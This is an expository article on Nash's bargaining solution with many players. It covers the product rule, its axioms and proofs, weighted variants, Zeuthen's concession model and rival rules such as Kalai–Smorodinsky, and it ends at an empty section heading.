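# Nash's bargaining solution and the product-of-utilities rule with many players

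## What is a bargaining problem, and what does Nash's rule choose?

In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two or more people can all gain by agreeing but want different agreements. For example, a firm and a union might bargain over wages, or a group of countries, each with a veto, might bargain over a common budget. The Nash bargaining solution picks the agreement with the largest product of everyone's gains, where a person's gain is how much more she gets from the agreement than she would if the talks failed. Nash (1950) proposed this rule for two people in *The Bargaining Problem*, and the same formula applies to any number.

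*Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) recounts that economists before Nash, including Edgeworth and Hicks, thought a bargain between two parties had no determinate outcome. Any agreement that left both sides better off and wasted nothing seemed as good a prediction as any other. Nash wanted a single answer, and according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), he found one as an undergraduate, in a paper for an elective course in international economics, before he knew that game theory existed.

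### Utility, lotteries and the feasible set

The gains in Nash's product are gains in utility as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined it in 1944, a number that represents a person's choices between lotteries. Suppose the best available outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. If someone is indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, her utility for the third outcome is 0.7. Nash lists the conditions under which such numbers exist. A person can compare any two prospects, her comparisons are transitive, small changes in probability don't change her preferences abruptly, and she will accept one of two equally good prizes in place of the other inside a lottery. The utility of a lottery is then the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. In Nash's example, a Mr. Smith knows that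 a coin toss tomorrow will bring him either a Buick or a Cadillac, so his utility tonight is halfway between the utilities of the two cars.

If a utility function u represents someone's choices, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, and it makes no sense to say that a gain of 12 for one person is larger than a gain of 5 for another. Changing the unit doesn't affect which agreement has the largest product. If one person's utilities double, the product doubles for every agreement, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

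Each possible agreement gives the n players a vector of utilities (u₁, …, uₙ), and the set of all these vectors is the feasible set, S. Nash assumes that S is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of S stays inside S, because players can agree to lotteries. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who can't decide between the park and the movies. They can agree to toss a coin, which gives each person the average of that person's utilities from the two outings. The resulting vector is the midpoint of the line between the vectors for the two outings. Nash also assumes that S is closed and bounded, which guarantees that some point in it has the largest product.

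The other half of the problem is the disagreement point d = (d₁, …, dₙ), the utilities the players receive if they do not agree. Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any single player can bring about d by refusing. Since the zero of each player's utility scale is arbitrary, authors often set it at dᵢ, so that each player's utility equals their gain from agreement.

With three or more players, a bargaining problem must also specify what happens if only some of them agree. In a pure bargaining problem, only the group of all players can produce a gain. The budget talks among countries with vetoes are an example, but a market with three traders isn't, since two of them can trade without the third.

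S and d fully describe a bargaining problem, so two negotiations about entirely different things count as the same problem if their utilities coincide. Kıbrıs says this has drawn criticism. The candidates for a sensible agreement lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible utility vectors from which no player can gain unless another loses. The frontier usually has infinitely many points, and earlier economists had not narrowed the outcome any further.

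### The product

Among the feasible vectors that give every player at least her disagreement utility, the Nash solution is the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

This expression is the Nash product. Its logarithm is the sum log(u₁ − d₁) + … + log(uₙ − dₙ), and because the logarithm is an increasing function, maximising the sum gives the same agreement. The sum is often easier to work with. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) uses it to restate the rule as a convex programme, the maximisation of a concave function over a convex set, which is a standard task for a computer.

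Convexity also makes the answer unique. Suppose two players had only two agreements available, worth (1, 2) and (2, 1), and no lotteries. Both products are 2, so the rule doesn't select one. If the players can toss a coin between the agreements, they can reach (1.5, 1.5), which has a product of 2.25. Whenever two different vectors tie, the point halfway between them has a larger product than either. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) defines a solution as a set of vectors, which allows ties.

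The weighted Nash solution is a variant that gives players unequal weight. It raises each player's gain to an exponent, usually interpreted as that player's bargaining power, and maximises the product of the results. If one player's exponent is twice another's, her gain enters the product twice for each time the other's enters once, as if she were two players with identical interests.

The product of two people's utilities has no obvious meaning, and Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018) call its interpretation a long-standing puzzle. They interpret the rule as maximising the probability that bargaining succeeds, because the chance that several independent people all agree is the product of their separate chances. Nash himself derived the product from four conditions on any reasonable rule. The rule can also be understood in percentages. A small change in the agreement raises the product when the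 percentage gains in utility of those who benefit add up to more than the percentage losses of those who are hurt. At the Nash solution, no such change is possible.

### Bill and Jack

Nash illustrated the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who have goods to swap but no money. Bill owns five goods and Jack owns four, and each man's utility for a bundle is the sum of his utilities for the goods in it. If they don't trade, neither gains any utility.

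In the solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, which are worth 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 to Bill. He receives the pen, toy and knife, worth 10 + 4 + 6 = 20 to him, so he gains 12. Jack receives goods worth 4 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 9 to him and gives up goods worth 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so he gains 5. The product of their gains is 60. The last column of the table shows the product if a single good goes to the other boy instead and the rest of the trade stays the same.

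| Good | Owner before | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack | Owner after | Product if this good alone goes the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | Bill | 2 | 4 | Jack | 14 × 1 = 14 |
| whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | Jack | 14 × 3 = 42 |
| ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | Jack | 14 × 4 = 56 |
| bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | Jack | 14 × 3 = 42 |
| box | Bill | 4 | 1 | Bill | 8 × 6 = 48 |
| pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | Bill | 2 × 6 = 12 |
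| toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | Bill | 8 × 6 = 48 |
| knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | Bill | 6 × 7 = 42 |
| hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | Jack | 14 × 3 = 42 |

Bill gives Jack the ball even though he values it twice as much as Jack does. Keeping it would raise Bill's gain from 12 to 14, about 17%, but cut Jack's from 5 to 4, which is 20%, so the product of their gains would fall from 60 to 56.

The trade would change if the numbers in the table were dollars and the men could also pay each other. They would do best to give each good to whoever values it more, for a total gain of 18 dollars, and the product of their gains is largest when they split that total equally. Bill would keep his ball, give up the book, take the pen, toy and knife, and pay Jack enough to leave each of them 9 dollars ahead. Nash likewise concludes that each bargainer gets the same profit in any case where utility is roughly proportional to money.

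### Equal gains and the greatest sum

The nine checks in the table don't prove that 60 is the maximum, because there are 512 ways to distribute nine goods between two people, plus lotteries over those distributions. A general property of the Nash solution lets us check all of them at once, and it holds for any number of players.

Let u* be the Nash solution and write gᵢ = uᵢ* − dᵢ for player i's gain, which is positive for everyone. Take any other feasible vector v. The players could agree on a lottery that gives v with a small probability p and u* otherwise. Player i's gain would change by p(vᵢ − uᵢ*), and the logarithm of her gain by approximately p(vᵢ − uᵢ*)/gᵢ. Since u* already has the largest sum of logarithms, these changes can't add up to a positive number:

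(v₁ − u₁*)/g₁ + … + (vₙ − uₙ*)/gₙ ≤ 0.

If each player has the weight λᵢ = 1/gᵢ, the inequality means that no feasible vector has a larger weighted sum of utilities, λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ, than u*. These weights also make every player's weighted gain λᵢgᵢ equal to 1, so the agreement gives everyone equal weighted gains as well as producing the greatest weighted total.

Conversely, an agreement maximizes the Nash product if it makes all the weighted gains equal and maximizes their sum. If each weighted gain at such an agreement is a positive number c, the weighted gains at any other agreement average at most c. The product of n positive numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal, so the product of the weighted gains at any other agreement is at most cⁿ, its value at the first agreement. The weights are constants, so dividing by them shows that the first agreement also maximizes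 the Nash product.

For Bill and Jack the weights are 1/12 and 1/5, or 5 and 12 after multiplying both by 60. The weighted sum is largest when each good goes to Jack if 12 times his utility for it exceeds 5 times Bill's, and to Bill otherwise. Jack gets the ball, which counts 12 for him and 10 for Bill, while the knife goes to Bill because it counts 30 for him and 24 for Jack. The other seven goods also go to the same person as in Nash's solution, with no ties, which rules out all the other distributions and every lottery over them.

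Geometrically, the vectors with the same Nash product as u* form a curved surface (a hyperbola when there are two players) that is tangent to S and touches it only at u*. A flat surface through u* separates the two, and the weights give its slope. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of utilities, with weights that match the frontier's slope there. The greatest-sum condition therefore rules out no point on the frontier, and the equal-gains condition, with the same weights, is needed to single one out.

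Salamanca Lugo, in *A Note on the Free Disposal Assumption and the Egalitarian Solutions*, traces the result to Harsanyi (1963) and Myerson (1991), while Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, credits Shapley (1969). The result is appealing because the weights come from the problem itself, so nobody has to decide beforehand how one person's utility compares with another's. Garrabrant (2022), in *Let's pretend that you are a utilitarian*, presents it as a way to reconcile utilitarians, who want the greatest total utility, with egalitarians, who care about the worst-off person.

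The reconciliation is more delicate with three players than with two, because the weighted gains must be exactly equal. Suppose A and B share one unit of utility, while C can have up to one unit of her own however they divide theirs. If A and B have equal weights and C has a tiny one, C's weighted gain is the smallest under almost any division. Nearly every division then maximises both the smallest weighted gain and the weighted sum, but the Nash solution is only the even division between A and B. Garrabrant concedes this in reply to a reader, and restores uniqueness by requiring that everyone's weighted gain be the same.

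For two people, the Nash point lies on the frontier between the agreement with the greatest unweighted sum of gains and the one with equal unweighted gains. Rachmilevitch shows that this can fail for three. Suppose three people divide one unit of a good, with utilities of 10, 5 and 1 per unit. The agreement with the greatest sum gives the whole good to the first person, and the one with equal gains gives each person a utility of about 0.77. The Nash solution gives each person a third of the good, so the second person gets a utility of about 1.67, more than in either of the other two agreements.

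### Three people divide one unit

A slightly less regular example is more useful for comparing bargaining procedures. Three people can divide one unit of a good if all three agree, and get nothing otherwise. The first two have utility x for a share of x. The third has utility √x, which makes her averse to risk. She values a certain quarter of the unit as much as a 50% chance of the whole unit, since √0.25 = 0.5. If they disagree, each person's utility is zero.

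The Nash product is x₁ × x₂ × √x₃, and its logarithm is log x₁ + log x₂ + ½ log x₃. At the maximum, a little more of the good must raise this sum equally whichever player receives it, so 1/x₁ = 1/x₂ = 1/(2x₃). The first two shares are therefore equal, and the third is half as large as each of them. Since the shares add up to 1, they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

At the Nash solution, the utilities are 0.4, 0.4 and about 0.447, and their product is about 0.0716. The product for an equal split is 0.0642. Compared with the equal split, the Nash solution raises the first two people's utilities by 20% each. It reduces the third person's share by 40%, but lowers her utility by only about 23% because her utility is the square root of her share.

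So the cautious negotiator gets less. Kıbrıs finds the same thing in a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff between 0 and 1. The Union wants it low and the candidate wants it high. When both have utilities proportional to what they get, the rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the candidate's utility is instead the square root of the tariff, the tariff drops to 1/3. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that in two-person bargaining a player's Nash payoff rises as her opponent becomes more averse to risk. In the three-person example, a weighted Nash solution would maximise the same product, x₁ × x₂ × √x₃, if all three players were indifferent to risk and the third had half the bargaining power of each of the others. The shares alone therefore don't reveal whether the third player is averse to risk or has less bargaining power.

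### Binding agreements and bargaining moves

Nothing so far explains how the three people would arrive at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One way to argue for this division is to state conditions that any acceptable rule should meet and prove that only one rule meets them. This axiomatic approach leaves out offers, threats and deadlines, and assumes that any agreement the players reach will bind them. Kuhn and colleagues record that Harsanyi, at the 1994 Nobel seminar, used this assumption to distinguish cooperative games, where players can make enforceable agreements, from non-cooperative games, where they cannot commit themselves.

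Serrano thinks enforcement should not be what separates cooperative from non-cooperative models, since a non-cooperative model of bargaining also needs someone to carry out the deal the players reach. (Nash wrote of "a sort of umpire".) On Serrano's account, the two kinds of model differ in how much the theorist describes. In a cooperative model, the theorist describes what each group can achieve. In a non-cooperative model, the theorist specifies who may move when, what each player knows at that moment, and what follows from every sequence of moves, and then works out how self-interested players would behave.

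The basic tool for that is the Nash equilibrium, a strategy for each player such that nobody can gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. In bargaining games it often permits too many outcomes, including some that rest on empty threats. Suppose one player proposes a division of a unit and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. If the second player's strategy is to refuse anything below half, the first does best to offer half, and the two strategies are in equilibrium. But if the second player were offered 0.3, she would do better to accept it than to refuse and get nothing. Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring that nobody can gain by deviating at any point of the game, including points that play never reaches.

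In longer games, delay has to reduce payoffs, or nobody would have a reason to settle. The usual method is to multiply a payoff by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each round of delay. If δ is 0.9, an agreement two rounds from now is worth 0.81 times as much as the same agreement today. Serrano also mentions reading δ as the probability that talks continue after a rejection. On either reading, players lose very little by rejecting one offer when δ is close to 1.

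The summary of Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) describes two derivations of the solution, one from axioms and one from a model of the negotiation. In the version published in 1953, Nash wrote that "each helps to justify and clarify the other". The Nash program is the project of deriving axiomatic solutions as equilibria of explicit bargaining games.

Deriving the Nash solution from a game may do little to justify it. Suppose the players receive the Nash solution if they all name it, and a bad outcome if they don't. Naming it is an equilibrium, but the same design works for any other rule, so we learn nothing about Nash's in particular. Serrano raises this objection and wants games whose rules refer to physical things, such as shares of a pie, and don't have to change with the players' preferences. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, warns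 that the predictions of even well-designed games can be highly sensitive to the details of the procedure.

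## Why do Nash's axioms lead to a product?

Nash derived the product from four axioms, or conditions on a bargaining rule. A rule in this sense is a function that picks one feasible utility vector from every bargaining problem, so an axiom can compare the rule's choices in different problems. For n players, the axioms are these:

- Pareto optimality: the rule never picks a vector if another feasible vector gives some player more and no player less.
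- Symmetry: if swapping the players' names never changes S or d, the rule gives every player the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of one player's utility does not change the agreement that the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks u from a set T, it also picks u from any smaller set S that still contains u and has the same disagreement point.

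Nash defended Pareto optimality by saying that each person wants as much as possible from the final bargain, and he described symmetry as "equality of bargaining skill". He didn't list scale invariance separately because he had already built it into his account of utility. He defended independence, the most disputed of the four axioms, at greater length. He argued that if two rational people would agree that u is a fair bargain when all of T is available, they should also be willing to agree not to try for anything outside S, as long as S contains u. They would then be bargaining over S, so u should be their bargain there too.

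The product rule satisfies all of the axioms. If someone could gain without anyone else losing, the product would rise, so its maximum is Pareto optimal. As we have seen, changing a player's unit doesn't change the best agreement. Removing options with smaller products doesn't change which option has the largest. In a symmetric problem, swapping two players' utilities at the maximum gives a point that also maximizes the product. Only one point does, so the two utilities must be equal. It is harder to show that no other rule satisfies all the axioms.

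### The proof

Let F be any rule that satisfies the axioms, let (S, d) be any bargaining problem, and let u* be its Nash solution. Scale invariance lets us set each player's zero at her disagreement utility and choose her unit so that her utility at u* is 1. The Nash solution is now (1, …, 1), and the largest product of utilities in S is 1. For the three people who divide a good into shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, this means dividing the first two people's utilities by 0.4 and the third person's by 0.447.

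In these units, the utilities in any feasible vector add up to at most n. The earlier lottery argument used the convexity of S to show that no feasible vector has a larger weighted sum than u* when each player's weight is one divided by her gain at u*. Every gain at u* is now 1, so the weights are all 1 and the largest sum is n. In the three-person example, an equal split gives rescaled utilities of about 0.83, 0.83 and 1.29, which add up to about 2.96.

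Now enclose S in a larger set T that treats the players alike. T contains every vector whose utilities add up to at most n and in which nobody's utility is below a common floor. Since S is bounded, we can put the floor low enough for all of S to fit. With two players T is a triangle, and with three it is a tetrahedron. (Nash drew a square instead, with one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. The set T is the one that Kıbrıs uses, and it works for any n.)

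Swapping players changes neither T nor the disagreement point, so by symmetry F gives everyone the same utility in T. The best such vector is (1, …, 1), so by Pareto optimality F must pick it. S is a subset of T that also contains (1, …, 1), so by independence F picks (1, …, 1) from S as well. In the original units, this means F picks u*, which completes the proof.

This argument uses the product only to choose the units. We could rescale any point on the frontier with positive gains to (1, …, 1), but if that point didn't maximise the product, some other feasible vector would have a sum above n, so S would not be contained in T.

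### What each axiom excludes

None of the four axioms follows from the other three, since for each one, some rule violates it but satisfies the rest.

Without Pareto optimality, the rule could always pick the disagreement point. Without symmetry, it could be a serial dictatorship, in which the first player takes the most she can without leaving anyone worse off than at the disagreement point, the second takes the most he can from what remains, and so on.

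Scale invariance excludes rules that compare one person's utility with another's. The most familiar is the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of utilities, but as Kıbrıs notes, it doesn't always pick a single vector. Maximising the sum of the square roots of the gains avoids ties and keeps the other three axioms. When two people divide one unit and each has a utility equal to her share, this rule gives them half each. If we double the first person's utility function, the rule gives her two thirds, although her preferences haven't changed.

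The standard example of a rule that breaks independence is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain without leaving anyone worse off than under disagreement. Two people dividing one unit again get half each. If we remove every division that gives the second person more than half, the most he could gain falls to a half and the rule gives him a third, even though the even division is still available. With three or more players, this rule can also violate Pareto optimality, so it no longer breaks only independence. A rule that breaks only independence for any number of players divides each player's gain by the largest gain that player could get, then maximises the sum of the square roots of these ratios.

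### Ratios and logarithms

The proof shows that the axioms lead to a product, but a reader can follow every step and still wonder why. A derivation using logarithms makes the reason clearer.

The argument begins with independence. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, proved that a rule satisfies independence exactly when it always picks the best vector according to some fixed comparison between pairs of vectors. Say that x beats y if the rule picks x from some set that contains y. If the rule picks x from S, then x beats every other vector in S, and none of them can beat x. If some y in S did, the rule would pick y from some set T that contains x. Both vectors lie in the overlap of S and T, so by independence the rule would have to pick both from the overlap, which is impossible because it picks only one vector from each set.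 As Peters and Wakker observe, requiring independence in effect means treating the bargainers as one decision-maker whose choices must be consistent.

These comparisons don't necessarily form a ranking, because they can run in a circle. In one of Peters and Wakker's three-player examples, (2, 1, 1) beats (1, 1, 2), which beats (1, 2, 1), which beats (2, 1, 1), even though the rule satisfies both independence and Pareto optimality. For two players, a mild continuity condition rules out circles. For three or more, even full continuity isn't enough, so one has to assume directly that there are no circles, an assumption economists call the strong axiom of revealed preference. The example doesn't contradict Nash's theorem, which assumes scale invariance, because the rule treats gains above 1 differently from gains below 1 and so isn't scale invariant.

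*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* derives a complete and transitive ranking for any number of players by another route. Its model includes feasible sets that aren't convex, and a rule may select several vectors at once. In that setting, any rule that satisfies efficiency, continuity and a version of independence for sets of choices maximises such a ranking.

Once we have a ranking of agreements, scale invariance largely determines its form. Suppose the players have gains of (3, 2, 4) under one agreement and (6, 1, 4) under another. Multiplying the first player's gains by 10 and dividing the third player's by 4 turns these into (30, 2, 1) and (60, 1, 1). Only the units have changed, so the two agreements must keep the same order. On either scale, moving from the first agreement to the second doubles the first player's gain, halves the second player's and leaves the third player's unchanged.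 Rescaling can't change these ratios, but it can change the sizes of the gains, so the ranking must depend on the ratios alone.

Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences. Whether x ranks above y then depends only on the differences log xᵢ − log yᵢ, and the rate at which one player's difference makes up for another's cannot vary. If tripling A's gain exactly makes up for halving B's, it does so wherever they start, so making the change twice shows that multiplying A's gain by nine exactly makes up for quartering B's. A theorem of de Finetti's then supplies a weight wᵢ for each player such that x ranks at least as high as y exactly when

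w₁(log x₁ − log y₁) + … + wₙ(log xₙ − log yₙ) ≥ 0.

Symmetry makes the weights equal, so the best agreement has the largest sum of the logarithms of the players' gains, and therefore the largest product of those gains. Proportional changes in different people's gains can be compared even when the sizes of their utilities can't, and the product counts everyone's proportional changes equally.

### Roth's shrinking argument

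Pareto optimality is a strong assumption about bargaining, since strikes and failed talks suggest that people with opposed interests waste possible gains. Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that Nash's theorem doesn't need it. He replaced Pareto optimality with strict individual rationality, the condition that every player ends up with more than her disagreement utility. This condition concerns what each player will accept on her own, not what the group could achieve together, and neither condition implies the other.

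Suppose three people can divide one unit of utility in any way, or throw some of it away, and a rule gives each of them 0.2 and wastes the rest. If everyone's utility is multiplied by 0.6, the new feasible set contains every division of at most 0.6 of a unit, and by scale invariance the rule must pick 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for each person. But the new set is also the old one with some options removed, and it still contains 0.2 for each. By independence the rule must still pick 0.2 for each, so it can't satisfy both axioms.

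The general argument has the same form. Suppose a rule picks z although some feasible t gives no player less and at least one player more. Multiply each player's utility by zᵢ/tᵢ. Every factor is at most 1, and at least one is less than 1. The shrunken set contains z, because the scaling moves t to z. By independence the rule still picks z, but by scale invariance it picks a point that gives at least one player less than z does. The two results can agree only if that player's gain at z is zero, which strict individual rationality forbids.

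For the shrunken set to lie inside the original, players must be able to discard utility. Roth adds to S every outcome they could reach this way, then uses independence to remove the additions, which don't affect the Pareto frontier. The argument works for any number of players. If the condition allows gains of zero, the only other rule that satisfies the axioms is the one that always picks disagreement. *Weakest collective rationality and the Nash bargaining solution* (Anbarci and Sun, 2011) weakens the requirement further, to an axiom weaker than both Roth's condition and the weak form of Pareto optimality. Together with the other three axioms, it still leaves only the Nash solution.

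### Dropping symmetry

If we keep strict individual rationality, scale invariance and independence but drop symmetry, the weighted Nash solutions are the only rules left. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved this for two players. As Qin, Shi and Tan (2009), in *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution*, present the theorem, everything depends on what the rule does in a single normalised problem, where disagreement gives everyone zero and the players can have any utilities that add up to at most 1. If the rule gives them w₁, …, wₙ there, then in every other problem it maximises

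(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ.

A small change to Nash's proof shows this for any n. Choose units so that the weighted solution of S is (w₁, …, wₙ) instead of (1, …, 1). The same lottery argument, with each logarithm multiplied by its player's weight, shows that w₁(v₁ − w₁)/w₁ + … + wₙ(vₙ − wₙ)/wₙ can't be positive for any feasible vector v. The sum simplifies to v₁ + … + vₙ − 1, so no feasible vector has utilities that add up to more than 1. S therefore lies inside the normalised problem, where the rule picks (w₁, …, wₙ), and by independence it picks the same vector from S.

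For example, if we know that three people would divide a unit of utility into 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, we can work out what they would do in any other problem. If the third person is risk-averse, with utility √x as in the earlier example, they divide the good into 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Equal weights would give 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Pareto optimality could not replace strict individual rationality here, because serial dictatorship would then also satisfy the axioms.

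Qin and colleagues trace the interpretation of the weights as bargaining power to Shubik in 1959. This interpretation doesn't explain why one player has more power than another. One explanation treats a player as several copies with identical interests, and another is based on who has the right to make proposals.

These proofs use lotteries to make the feasible set convex. Qin and colleagues ask what happens without them, and their main example is a pair of firms that sell the same product and can't pay each other. Firm 1 produces at no cost and firm 2 at a cost of 10 per unit, while buyers demand 20 − p units at a price of p. Firm 1 would earn 100 if it had the market to itself, and firm 2 would earn 25. A coin toss over who gets the market would therefore give them expected profits of 50 and 12.5. Without the coin toss, firm 1 can earn only about 40 when firm 2 earns 12.5, so the frontier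 bends inwards. The product of the two profits still has a single maximum, because the set of their logarithms is convex.

For two players, Qin and colleagues prove that this kind of convexity in logarithms, with no straight downward-sloping segment on the frontier, is necessary and sufficient for every weighted product to have a unique maximum. They also give a problem that lacks it, whose frontier runs in straight lines from (1, 0) to (0.3, 0.2) to (0, 1). With a weight of about 0.56 on the first player, the weighted product has two maxima, at roughly (0.56, 0.13) and (0.21, 0.44). Zhou proved in 1997 that a single-valued rule satisfying the three axioms must still maximise some weighted product on such sets, but the axioms don't determine which of two tied agreements it picks.

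### Zeuthen's concessions

Twenty years before Nash, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a theory of how negotiators, particularly unions and employers, make concessions. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, restated the theory in terms of modern utility and showed that it leads to the Nash solution.

Suppose A and B can divide $100 but get nothing if they disagree. A's utility is the number of dollars she gets, and B's is the square root of the number he gets. A proposes $75 for herself and $25 for B. B proposes $51 for A and $49 for himself. Each can give in to the other's proposal or hold out and risk a breakdown.

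If A gives in, she gets 51. If she holds out and B gives in, she gets 75. So holding out is worthwhile for her if the probability of breakdown is below (75 − 51)/75, or 32%. B's utility is √25 = 5 if he gives in and √49 = 7 if A does, so his limit is (7 − 5)/7, or about 29%. Under Zeuthen's rule, the player less willing to risk conflict concedes next, which here is B.

B has to concede enough to make A the one less willing to risk a breakdown. Suppose he now proposes $64 for A and $36 for himself. A's limit drops to (75 − 64)/75, about 15%, while B's is (6 − 5)/6, about 17%, so A must concede next. B's concession has also raised the product of utilities at his proposal from 51 × 7 = 357 to 64 × 6 = 384, which is more than the 75 × 5 = 375 at A's proposal.

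This happens at every concession. Call A's proposal x and B's proposal y, and measure utilities from disagreement. A's limit is 1 − u_A(y)/u_A(x), and B's is 1 − u_B(x)/u_B(y). Rearranging shows that B's limit is the lower one exactly when

u_A(x) × u_B(x) > u_A(y) × u_B(y).

The player whose proposal has the smaller product therefore concedes until their proposal has the larger one. If neither stops conceding early, the proposals meet where the product is largest, with about $66.67 for A and $33.33 for B, the cautious player. The candidate country in Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation also ended up with a third.

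Zeuthen's rule gives the product a role in an actual negotiation. But it assumes that the player with the lower limit, here B, concedes. It doesn't show that conceding is in B's interest, and he might do better to hold out and hope that A loses her nerve.

### The solution in terms of preferences

Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, used much the same comparison of risks to define the solution itself. They describe agreements in physical terms, such as dollars or tariffs, and each of the two players by her preferences between lotteries. An agreement y is a solution if, whenever one player would rather demand an alternative x at some risk of breakdown than accept y, the other would find insisting on y at the same risk at least as good as accepting x.

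An even division between A and B fails. A could demand $60 at a 15% risk of breakdown, which is worth 0.85 × 60 = 51 to her, more than the $50 she has. If B insists on his $50 at the same risk, his expected utility is 0.85 × √50, or about 6.0. Accepting the remaining $40 gives him about 6.3, so he would give in.

If A demands $75 instead of the $66.67 she gets at the Nash solution, she is better off only if the risk of breakdown is below about 11%. B prefers insisting on his $33.33 to accepting $25 at any risk up to about 13%, so he prefers to resist whenever A's demand is worth making. For players who maximise expected utility, this test reduces to the same inequality between products as Zeuthen's rule, so it also selects the Nash solution.

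Stated this way, the solution requires no multiplication or utility numbers. It also shows why caution puts a player at a disadvantage. If B becomes more averse to risk, he will give in to some demands he would previously have resisted, so an agreement that used to pass the test may now fail.

Rubinstein and colleagues derive this solution from revised versions of Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence. They don't need scale invariance, because there are no utility scales to change. Their version of independence keeps the possible agreements fixed and changes one player's preferences. Suppose the solution is y, and she becomes more reluctant to take risks for anything she likes better than y, while her attitude to worse agreements stays the same. She now has fewer objections to y, and she can still resist the other player's demands, so y should remain the solution. I find no counterpart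 to this argument in Nash's own defence of independence, which is about promises to ignore options.

The definition also covers people who don't maximise expected utility, for example because they give too much weight to small probabilities. For them, there may be no solution or several. In *Existence and uniqueness of ordinal Nash outcomes*, Hanany and Safra (2000) found necessary and sufficient conditions for exactly one solution to exist.

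## Which of the axioms are disputed, and what do rival rules choose?

Most of the dispute is about independence and scale invariance. Nash's theorem still holds without Pareto optimality, and without symmetry the axioms still lead to a weighted product. Two other assumptions are easier to overlook: that a coin toss can be better for the group than either of its outcomes, and that the group can rank any two agreements.

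### Independence and each player's best outcome

Take again two people, A and B, who divide one unit and have utilities equal to their shares. If a law prevents B from taking more than half, the product rule still gives them half each, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule changes its split to 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, so that each gets the same fraction of their best possible outcome.

The argument for moving the agreement in A's favor is that the even division now gives B the most he could ever get, while A still gets only half of her best outcome. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* quotes the economist William Thomson's question about a loss of options that falls mainly on one player: "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?"

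The case for keeping the equal split is that B never had the power to take more than half. All he can do alone is refuse, and the law doesn't change what he gets by refusing. A critic can answer that A may have settled for half because B could demand more, so losing those larger demands weakens B's position. Whether that is true depends on how people negotiate, which the axioms leave out.

In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) sets each player's disagreement utility at 0 and best outcome at 1, then looks for the two-person problem in which two given rules choose the most distant points. For Nash's product rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, that problem is the capped division with B's utility doubled. The product rule picks (1/2, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (2/3, 2/3), about 0.37 apart. B looks like the favoured player in these units, since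 he can get his best outcome and still leave A with a utility of 1/2. Steinerberger thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives no weight to this advantage and the product rule perhaps gives it too much.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed replacing independence with a monotonicity axiom. If new options appear and the other player's best possible gain stays the same, a player should not end up with less. The product rule violates this. Suppose A and B can choose between agreements worth (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), or any lottery over them. The product rule picks (0.75, 0.75). Now a fourth agreement worth (1, 0.7) becomes available. Neither player's best outcome has changed, and whatever utility A receives, B can now have at least as much as before. But the product rule switches to the new agreement, and B drops from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both players about 0.77.

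A defender of the product rule can point out that B loses 7% while A gains 33%. Someone choosing for both might well think that worthwhile. But B could fairly complain that better opportunities have made him worse off.

For two players, monotonicity together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance leaves only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The proof that Kıbrıs gives works in the opposite direction from Nash's, adding options to a symmetric problem instead of removing them:

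- Choose units so that each player's best gain is 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then gives both players the same utility, x.
- Consider a smaller problem that contains only (x, x), (1, 0), (0, 1), disagreement and the lotteries over them. It treats the players alike, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (x, x).
- Add the remaining options. Neither player's best gain changes, so by monotonicity neither can end up with less than x. Since (x, x) is on the Pareto frontier, neither can end up with more.

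Barry Nalebuff raised a related complaint in 2021. The product rule counts each player's gain over disagreement, but one could equally count what each player sacrifices compared with their best outcome, which can lead to a different agreement. At the even division in the capped example, A and B gain the same amount, but A sacrifices half a unit and B sacrifices nothing. The two approaches agree under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because players who receive the same fraction of their best gain also give up the same fraction of it. Nalebuff showed that the product rule lacks this property even though he had adapted the independence axiom to allow for it. *On perspective invariance in bargaining* takes up his complaint and proposes a different adaptation.

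### Comparing needs

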